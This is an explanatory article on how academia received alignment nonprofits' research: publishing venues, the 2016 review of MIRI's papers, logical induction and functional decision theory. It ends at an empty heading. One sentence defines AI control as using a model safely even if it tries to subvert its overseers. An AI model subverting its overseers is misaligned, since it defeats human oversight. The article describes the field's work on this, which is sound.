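# How academia has received the research of independent alignment nonprofits

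## How alignment nonprofits publish, and how academic reception is measured

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Universities and AI companies do much of it, and so do independent alignment nonprofits. These are charity-funded groups that work mainly on AI safety and belong to neither a university nor an AI company. They publish much of their work on web forums or as papers without peer review. Academics have built heavily on some of that work and have rejected or ignored the rest. Some people in the field think the neglected work was weak, while others think it was sound but had no suitable conference, journal or index.

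### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of these nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Its researchers became known for agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs and make decisions. By June 2024, MIRI was moving from technical research to advocacy and governance, according to *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, a directory of safety groups.

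The others are much younger. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, and it trains language models that anyone can download and study. Redwood Research (founded 2021) works on AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. The Center for AI Safety (2022) builds benchmarks and datasets and organises public statements on AI risk. FAR.AI (2022) studies how AI systems fail under attack and runs research workshops. METR (2023) measures what AI models can do on their own. It grew out of the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a theory group founded in 2021. All are small, with roughly five to thirty people each on technical safety work in 2025.

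Any tally of "nonprofit citations" depends on how the person counting classifies borderline cases. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016, studies the same problems as the independent nonprofits inside the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute did so inside Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. MATS, a fellowship that started in 2021, pairs new researchers with mentors from labs, nonprofits and universities, so one MATS paper may list all three kinds of affiliation. The nonprofit Ought turned its research assistant, Elicit, into a separate company in 2023, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015.

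Working at a nonprofit also changes what a researcher gains by publishing. University scientists need refereed papers to get and keep a post. Nonprofits live mostly on philanthropy, above all from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), and philanthropists can read research on a forum as easily as in a journal. In *Publish or perish*, the machine learning academic David Krueger recounted urging safety researchers outside academia to submit their work to machine learning venues. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and did not have the time. Krueger suggested tying their funding to "legible outputs". He called his account stylised, and it covers only a few conversations, so it does not show how common these views were.

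### Where a result can go

The quickest way to publish is a forum post. Research posted on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018, appears immediately, without going to referees, and readers discuss it in the comments. The people who built the Alignment Forum chose this deliberately because they thought a forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review than a conference or journal. Some users agree. Under the LessWrong copy of *Publish or perish*, a commenter who had moved there from neuroscience called waiting for referees "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". But forum readers, unlike referees, haven't agreed to review anything, so a post may draw detailed criticism from experts or no comments at all.

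Forum posts mostly fall outside Google Scholar, the free search engine that many researchers use to find papers and count citations. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles, and forums consist mostly of essays and conversation. However, an author can put a single PDF on a personal web page, with the title in large type, the authors' names beneath it and a reference list at the end, and Google's software should normally add it within several weeks. A nonprofit can therefore get a report indexed without anyone's approval, and when its work is missing from the index, part of the reason is that it did not make such a PDF.

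A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. arXiv's volunteer moderators, all subject experts, check that each submission is scholarly and in the right category. According to the server's page on *Volunteer Moderators*, they "are not referees" and typically check ten papers a day in about ten minutes. Most papers go up within days, and Google Scholar indexes preprints.

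Two recent rules have made it harder to post papers on arXiv. Until January 2026, a newcomer needed only an email address at a reputable academic or research institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that a first-time author now needs the endorsement of an established arXiv author in the same field, because arXiv was receiving more fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. University newcomers thus lost their advantage over people whose employers arXiv did not recognise. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the second rule, which bars computer scientists from posting survey articles and position papers until a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. This rule affects nonprofits that argue about future risks, since their papers may have no experiment to report. Moderators had already rejected some papers that began as forum posts.

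A workshop paper is written for a workshop, a meeting, usually one day long, that outside researchers propose and run as part of a large conference. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals for its December 2026 meeting. The conference's reviewers assess the proposals, but each workshop's organisers handle the papers. They issue a call for papers and find reviewers, and their review is usually less demanding than the main conference's. The suggested deadline for papers was 29 August, about fifteen weeks before the workshops. Workshop papers are generally non-archival, which means that they do not count as formal publications and can be submitted elsewhere. Google Scholar can index one if somebody posts the PDF in a form its software can read.

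A main-conference paper goes through full review for the proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) or ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The handbook of NeurIPS (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Authors submit up to nine pages of main text in a fixed template, with their names removed.
2. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids in assigning them.
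3. The reviewers write reports, and the authors answer in writing. They may report new results but may not revise the paper.
4. The reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair, a senior researcher who then makes the decision together with a more senior colleague.

In 2026 the NeurIPS process took twenty weeks, from 6 May to 24 September, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). The call lists 21 topics. It names neither alignment nor safety, but the list is open-ended and the organisers welcome work that fits no existing category. NeurIPS also accepts submissions that have already appeared as preprints or at non-archival workshops, so a result can start as a forum post and pass through every stage up to the proceedings. Google Scholar indexes conference papers.

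Journals have no submission deadlines, so an editor looks for referees whenever a paper arrives. The referees may ask for revisions several times. A reply may take a few months from a machine learning journal and a year from a philosophy journal. Google Scholar routinely indexes journal articles. Machine learning papers can also be published in journals, but comparatively few are. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers to its December meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, while a main conference accepts several thousand papers a year.

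### Why machine learning uses conferences and philosophy uses journals

Journals are more prestigious than conferences in most academic fields, but computer science is the exception. In *Choosing a venue*, Michael Ernst advises computer scientists to prefer conferences, partly for their higher status. He describes that status as partly a historical accident, which has persisted because the best researchers send their papers to venues that are already prestigious.

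Conferences also have practical advantages. In *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, in Communications of the ACM (2016), the theorist Boaz Barak argued that deadlines make reviewing efficient, because a conference recruits its reviewers in advance and judges papers in a batch, whereas a journal editor chases referees for each paper separately. He estimated that the papers he processed in six months as a conference chair would have taken him decades at his journal's pace. Conference committees also change every year and include younger people who know current work. In response to the complaint that conference reviews are hasty, he argued that if a community writes *X* papers a year and spends *Y* hours reviewing them, each paper gets *Y*/*X* hours on average, whatever the venue. He granted that journals are better at checking correctness and at working with an author on a finished text. Another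 drawback of conferences is the constant deadlines, which Yoshua Bengio, in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, described as coming roughly every two months.

Philosophers have less need to publish quickly. An argument in decision theory does not become outdated within months, and its value depends on whether each step holds, which slow refereeing is good at testing. Leading philosophy journals often accept fewer than one submission in ten, and philosophers mostly use conferences to try out drafts. Alignment nonprofits have produced papers on training neural networks, which belong in the conference system, and papers on rational choice, which belong in the journal system. Agent foundations, which mixes theorems with philosophical argument about machines, does not clearly fit either system.

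Barak also wished that work could "count" without appearing in a conference or journal. He wanted people to post results online, without taking up referees' time, when those results are useful to specialists but not yet of interest to a wider community. The Alignment Forum comes close to this, except that academic hiring committees do not count what appears there.

### Citation counts and acceptance rates

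A paper's citation count is the number of indexed works that list it among their references. Google Scholar groups the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work and adds their citations together, so a preprint keeps its citations when it later appears in proceedings. Software reads the reference lists without manual correction and misses some references. For nonprofits, a larger gap comes from references in works that Google Scholar doesn't index. Fifty forum posts that build on a paper add nothing to its count if none of them are indexed.

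*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025, an acceptance rate of 24.52%. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or about 27% (ICML, 2026). Since both conferences reject most submissions, one rejected alignment paper is not a sign of hostility or of unusual weakness. Showing that a conference treats nonprofits badly would require evidence that their papers fare worse there than papers of similar quality from elsewhere.

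### The quality explanation and the venue explanation

The quality explanation is that referees rejected a piece of work, or other authors did not cite it, because it was weak. A commenter under *Publish or perish* who writes for both journals and forums wrote that researchers easily persuade themselves they are making progress with work that referees would have "quickly demolished as duplicative of work you're unaware of" or as badly thought through. If this explanation is right, experts who read the work closely should find it weak and be able to point to the faulty step, the missing comparison or the earlier paper with the same result. Rewriting the presentation should not help, because it would not correct these faults.

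According to the venue explanation, the work failed because no suitable venue, reviewers or index existed for it. Another commenter in the same discussion, who does alignment research close to neuroscience, had nothing that would fit at a machine learning conference. This commenter argued that getting the results of some projects into one would cut a researcher's other output by half or more, and that lots of important technical work is hard to explain to people who have put no effort into the subfield. If the venue explanation is right, the same content should succeed once somebody repackages it for the right readers. Neglected work should be unread rather than refuted, and referees should complain about unfamiliar terms and poor fit but seldom about mistakes. Good ideas should also appear later in academic papers, perhaps under other names. The commenter expected university researchers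 who follow the forums to bring them into those papers, in which case those researchers may get the citations.

These predictions are hard to test. When authors rewrite a paper for referees, they usually also add experiments, find earlier work and drop claims they cannot support. The commenter who writes for both kinds of outlet reported having to think more clearly for reviewed work. A paper that succeeds on its second attempt therefore supports the venue explanation only to the extent that the first version already contained its main claims and evidence. Authors also choose which posts to rewrite, and presumably choose their best. A lack of response from experts is ambiguous too, because they may never have seen a post, or may have glanced at it and decided it was not worth an hour of their time.

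Some objections could fit either explanation. A machine learning referee might reject a theoretical paper because it contains no experiments. That is a valid criticism if the paper makes a claim about how real systems behave, but if it proves a theorem about ideal agents, it was sent to the wrong referee. The case is different when researchers don't submit their work because they think it isn't worth the effort. No referee has assessed that work, and a suitable venue may have existed.

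Both explanations can hold for one paper. A forum post might report a real effect in a neural network, overlook two earlier papers on it, and use vocabulary that only regular readers of the forum understand. A referee would be right to reject it for omitting those papers, and the author would also be right to complain that the referee hadn't understood the result.

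## MIRI's mathematics before academic reviewers, 2015 to 2018

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much money to give MIRI, commissioned academics to review MIRI's early mathematical papers and published many of their reports. Referees' reports on rejected papers usually stay private, so outsiders rarely learn whether the referees found mistakes or just didn't see the point of the work. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, had predicted the outcome of the reviews, and he published his predictions too.

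### The design of the 2016 review

MIRI had done full-time technical research only since 2013, mostly on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy found this research hard to assess because it often fitted no academic subfield, and few people had the background to judge it. It asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff, and reviewed five:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which had appeared in the proceedings of the conference Interactive Theorem Proving in 2015
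- *Inductive Coherence*, a preprint by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a preprint by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy
- a result called logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

All but the first dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to check. Someone who knows how to calculate π still doesn't know offhand whether its trillionth digit is a 7, and 10% seems a reasonable guess. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that guess, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, including the digits of π. Soares expected any advanced AI to face this problem, and thought a theory of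 it would help people build systems whose reasoning they could understand.

Open Philanthropy used two groups of reviewers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student judged whether the arguments were sound, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also judged whether the work would make AI safer. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, saw the work on logical induction, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

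### What three of the papers proved

Fallenstein and Kumar worked with software that checks proofs written in higher-order logic (HOL). Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will apply the same rule to its own successor, so the original program must rely on proofs in its own logic. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, which seems to rule out relying on such proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this problem by assuming that certain very large sets exist. If *n* of these sets are enough to prove a statement inside the system, the statement is true provided *n* + 1 of them exist. A program that starts with enough of these assumptions can therefore replace itself a fixed number of times, using up one assumption each time.

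In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of this paper called its results "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that the authors hadn't tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

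*Inductive Coherence* is about computer programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they run for longer. No program can compute a fully consistent set of such probabilities, so at best it can approach one over time. Garrabrant and his colleagues required the probabilities to respect known logical relationships along the way. If two claims exclude each other, for instance, their probabilities should soon add up to no more than 1, even if nobody can yet tell which claim is false. *Inductive Coherence* proves that a program can meet this requirement.

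One outside reviewer saw no reason why these were the right properties to ask for. The reviewer noted that the program's running time grew double-exponentially, and suspected that nobody could tell at any moment how close its probabilities were to their final values. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer wrote of the researchers: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The other reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new program gave sensible probabilities and earlier programs did not.

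*Asymptotic Convergence* is about learning from results that arrive late. A forecaster predicts the outputs of longer and longer computations, and must make many more predictions before learning whether the early ones were right. It draws on a set of experts and tries to do about as well as the best of them. The paper shows that if the delays can grow without limit, no method is guaranteed to achieve this on average. It also gives an algorithm that eventually predicts as well as the best expert, provided that expert always makes the best prediction possible from the data so far.

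Both outside reviewers were unimpressed. One wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer also found gaps in the proof of an important lemma, named relevant papers that the paper missed or misdescribed, and asked why it didn't use the simplest standard algorithm.

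Experts should find faults like these if the quality explanation is right, but some were less serious than they looked. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the standard algorithm fails on an example the authors had constructed to make it fail. Taylor posted clarifications of two disputed steps in the proof. But Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and the notation more unusual than necessary, because MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield". He also agreed with nearly all of the review that estimated the work would take a day or two.

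### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It made an exception for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper and said opinions on *Optimal Predictors* were very mixed. It compared the reviewed papers as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year, although the reviewed papers were only part of its work.

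The advisers doubted the work's relevance more than its quality. They generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if researchers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the training of large neural networks. One adviser thought the admired paper was the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because future AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

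Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment, since Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values at length as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it.

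### MIRI's predictions and its defence

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated the chances that outside reviewers would find each paper "good", "meh" or "bad". The table compares his estimates with what happened.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Strongly positive |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Apparently sound but not very interesting or impressive |
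| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Negative, with gaps in the proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would not be impressed. He had already seen reviews of MIRI's work from IJCAI, a large AI conference, and he expected similar complaints that the mathematics might not be hard and that its purpose was unclear. However, he gave the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good reception, and he wrote that serious technical flaws would surprise him. His correct forecast of the general tone doesn't help establish whether the papers were weak or the reviewers lacked the context to appreciate them, because someone who knew either to be true would have made the same forecast.

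MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. Soares's main defence was that the reviewers had judged two papers separately when they mattered only together. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relationships, and *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a way to learn from statistical patterns, such as how often 7 appears among the digits of π. The simple methods for doing each were incompatible, and trying to reconcile them had led Garrabrant to logical induction. Soares also considered even a slow, double-exponential running time an improvement, because existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

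Eliezer Yudkowsky had offered a more general defence before the reviews. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Reviewers may react this way to some good ideas, but they also do so to trivial ones, and accepting this as a complete defence would mean that no review could count against MIRI. A fairer test is whether an idea leads to something better, and the two criticised papers did well by that standard.

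The choice of papers also hurt MIRI. Soares had counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result. His list also included *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in 2016. In game theory, players who learn about one another can go wrong if they haven't considered the strategies the others are using. The paper describes a large class of strategies for which this doesn't happen. MIRI regarded it as the only paper on the list written with academics in mind, and Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good reception. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria, possibly because it built on earlier work by Christiano and MIRI, and Open Philanthropy was trying to avoid asking its advisers about research connected with their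 own.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), was not persuaded, and told Soares why in an online discussion in October 2016. He argued that MIRI had received about as fair a hearing as it could have hoped for, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on its agenda, and outside experts had read the papers. Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was not doing much good research than that all these people had failed to understand it. He added that MIRI should have submitted the papers that were best by academic standards. Soares replied that he and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other about what the papers were meant to show. He also admitted that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week.

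Lewis bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

### How logical induction works

MIRI released the result that changed Open Philanthropy's mind in September 2016. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market and defined good reasoning as setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. The definition has five parts:

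1. **Prices.** Every sentence φ in a formal mathematical language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* its price lies between $0 and $1, and this price is the reasoner's probability for φ.
2. **Proofs.** A slow process publishes theorems. By day *n* it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. **Traders.** Each day a trader chooses how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell, based on the prices so far. A trader counts as efficient if the time needed to work out the day's strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
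4. **Exploitation.** On each day, one values a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true and false that is still consistent with the published theorems. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit.
5. **The criterion.** The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

An example from the paper shows how a bad price leads to exploitation. On some day the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first and sells three of the second and one of the third, at a net cost of $2.47. Once the process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three. Even if Goldbach's conjecture is true and the trader owes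 $1 on it, the trader makes 53 cents. If the prices never changed, the trader could do this every day and earn unlimited profits at limited risk, so a logical inductor must change them.

The same reasoning works for claims that nobody has proved. If the market kept charging 30 cents for claims of the form "the *n*th digit of π is a 7", a trader could sell them all and profit, since about one in ten pays out. So the price approaches 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits better. If two claims cannot both be true and their prices total well over $1, a trader can profit by selling both before anyone knows which is false. The single criterion covers both the statistical patterns and the logical relationships that the two earlier papers handled separately.

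To show that such a market can exist, "Logical Induction" has to deal with sentences about the market itself. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below that price it pays $1, so traders want to buy it, and at 50 cents or more it pays nothing, so they want to sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The paper therefore requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. The paper's algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and looks each day for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

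The criterion is a weaker version of an old standard in the philosophy of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities should never allow a bookmaker to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the person is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the person doesn't can construct such bets, so the standard requires knowledge of all mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues protected the reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing power. They listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty, and their algorithm satisfies 12. They had designed it for only two of the 12, that it be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed.

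The reviewers' complaints about the earlier papers still apply to some extent. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that might take, and Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It improved on the earlier papers by deriving many desirable properties from one simple condition.

### One expert and $3.75 million

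In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributed the grant partly to a machine learning researcher's "very positive review" of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the machine learning community and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

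According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was the largest contribution MIRI had ever received. It provided $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend, on the condition that MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere.

A philosopher of science who posted as Dunja objected to Open Philanthropy's new grant to MIRI in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* (2018). The grant was more than seven times the size of the first, but Open Philanthropy had explained it in a few paragraphs. When Dunja asked for more detail, Open Philanthropy said it lacked permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Dunja argued that a panel of experts rather than one person should assess a project's methods, and that a funder should give weight to the applicants' publication record. MIRI's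 looked thin, with no journal articles since 2015, five conference papers in 2016 (some apparently technical reports) and nothing in proceedings in 2017. Dunja also pointed out that the grant was more than double a European Research Council starting grant (about €1.5 million), although those go to individual researchers and their teams and this one supported a whole organisation.

The objection to the procedure is strong. In 2016 anyone could read most of the reviews and judge their reasoning, while in 2017 outsiders had to trust Open Philanthropy's description of a single review. A funder that keeps looking for an enthusiastic expert will also probably find one, whatever the quality of the work. However, none of the eight academics from 2016 had seen logical induction, so their opinions do not simply outweigh this expert's. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would not generally make such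 a grant to any lab based on one review alone.

The objection about publication was partly mistaken. *Logical Induction* had appeared in shortened form in July 2017, months before MIRI announced the grant, in the refereed proceedings of TARK, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge that brings together computer scientists, economists and philosophers. The donors and forum readers discussed the longer version, which remained a preprint of more than a hundred pages. The shortened version has a different title, so anyone counting citations has to look up two papers and may find only one.

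Academics have also continued working on the problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University wrote with two co-authors, extended the subject from beliefs to decisions. It appeared in TARK's 2023 proceedings. One co-author, Abram Demski, worked at MIRI, so the paper is better evidence that the topic had an academic venue than that outsiders had taken it up independently.

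### MIRI stops publishing by default

A year after the grant, MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would release a result only if somebody explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy applied mainly to a new programme in which MIRI wrote software to explore alternatives to current machine learning.

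Soares feared that a deep insight into aligning AI might also help others build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. Researchers who worried about this reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Writing for outsiders also took time that Soares thought MIRI could not spare. These were his main reasons for the policy, and they had little to do with referees. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism.

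But Soares's experience of academic publishing made secrecy seem like less of a loss. MIRI's research aimed at what he called deconfusion, which meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that there "appears to be no venue in AI" for a paper whose message is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now a little less so. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's account of rational choice), and he didn't expect them to. He also blamed himself, because the papers he had written for academics did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him in the first place. The 2016 reviewers had made a similar complaint.

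Soares's claim fits the informal insights better than it fits the theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar's proof software, the grain-of-truth paper and logical induction had all appeared in the refereed proceedings of specialist conferences within about two years. MIRI could publish its mathematics when it had a finished result and submitted it to the right specialists, but it had more trouble convincing them that the result mattered for AI.

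MIRI continued to publish some papers after 2018. Its *Revisions*, an incomplete list of papers it edited after release, includes two from 2019: *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant based on slides and blog posts from 2018. But academics could neither review nor cite the private programme. When MIRI announced in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed, outsiders had almost nothing in print from which to work out why.

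## Functional decision theory in philosophy journals

Functional decision theory, the account of rational choice that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, addresses a puzzle that philosophers have argued about in print since 1969. Philosophy journals were an obvious place to send it, so Soares's complaint that AI had no venue for MIRI's kind of progress did not apply. One journal rejected a paper on the theory in about 2018, and another published a different paper on it in 2020. The referee of the rejected paper put much of his report online, so readers can compare his objections with both papers.

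### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B.

Evidential decision theorists take only box B because they choose the act that would be the best news. An agent who takes only box B can be 99% sure that it is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent who takes both can be 99% sure that box B is empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

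Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best effects. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Causal theorists therefore take both boxes, and they usually receive $1,000.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that the agent should think of her choice as the output of a mathematical function, which turns her beliefs and goals into an action, and ask which output would be best. They compared the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes little sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stays the same. Likewise, if the agent's function had a different output,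 a good predictor would have made a different prediction. The expected payoffs are the same as for the evidential theorist, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the functional theorist takes one box.

All three kinds of theorist maximise expected value, E(*V*). They differ in what they suppose when they evaluate an act *a*:

- evidential: E(*V* | act = *a*)
- causal: E(*V* | do(act = *a*))
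- functional: E(*V* | do(output of my decision function = *a*))

Here "do" means setting something to a value and updating only the things that depend on it.

Evidential and functional theorists disagree when a correlation doesn't come from a prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist abstains because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, while a functional theorist smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares thought one-boxing and smoking were both correct, and that finding a single rule that led to both was a big advance.

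The two also disagree if both boxes are transparent. The predictor now fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing two full boxes. Suppose the agent does see two full boxes. Causal and evidential theorists prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and take both. The functional theorist takes only box B, because she evaluates her function's possible outputs as if she had not yet seen what the predictor did. If *q* is the probability that she would take both boxes on finding box B empty, her sums are:

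- leave box A when both are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- take both when both are full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

The first is larger whatever *q* is. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that leaving a visible $1,000 behind looks strange, but argued that people who would take it almost never see a full box B. They also argued that the problem has the same structure as one in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she can tell that the traveller will pay her once they reach the city. Many people think the traveller should pay, although by then the driver can't take back the lift.

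### The referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a journal he did not name. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after major revisions, but they rejected the paper, which Yudkowsky and Soares had already revised once. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wrote that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first of these standards.

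Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong, but he did not count that against the paper. "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers," he wrote. He believed the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision, and pointed out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders. As a referee, Schwarz is not the best judge of his own fairness, but most of his complaints are specific enough to check against the public preprint, whose wording differs somewhat from the version he read.

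Several of the complaints were easy to address. Yudkowsky and Soares switched between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if her *theory* recommended taking one box. If box B is empty, the ordinary answer to the first question is that she would get an empty box. Schwarz advised them to use only the second question. He also wrote that the paper mentioned neither of two earlier theories that closely resembled theirs, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. The preprint does cite a different work by Gauthier in a list of similar ideas, but it doesn't explain how the new theory differs from his.

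Schwarz also objected that the paper treated rival theories as known failures. Defenders of evidential decision theory, such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, had published answers to cases like the smoking lesion, and most causal theorists did not accept that the standard counterexamples to their view were counterexamples. The preprint partly concedes the point about the smoking lesion, which it discusses for several pages before calling the problem "badly confused" and recommending that philosophers abandon it.

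### Impossible suppositions and a borrowed theorem

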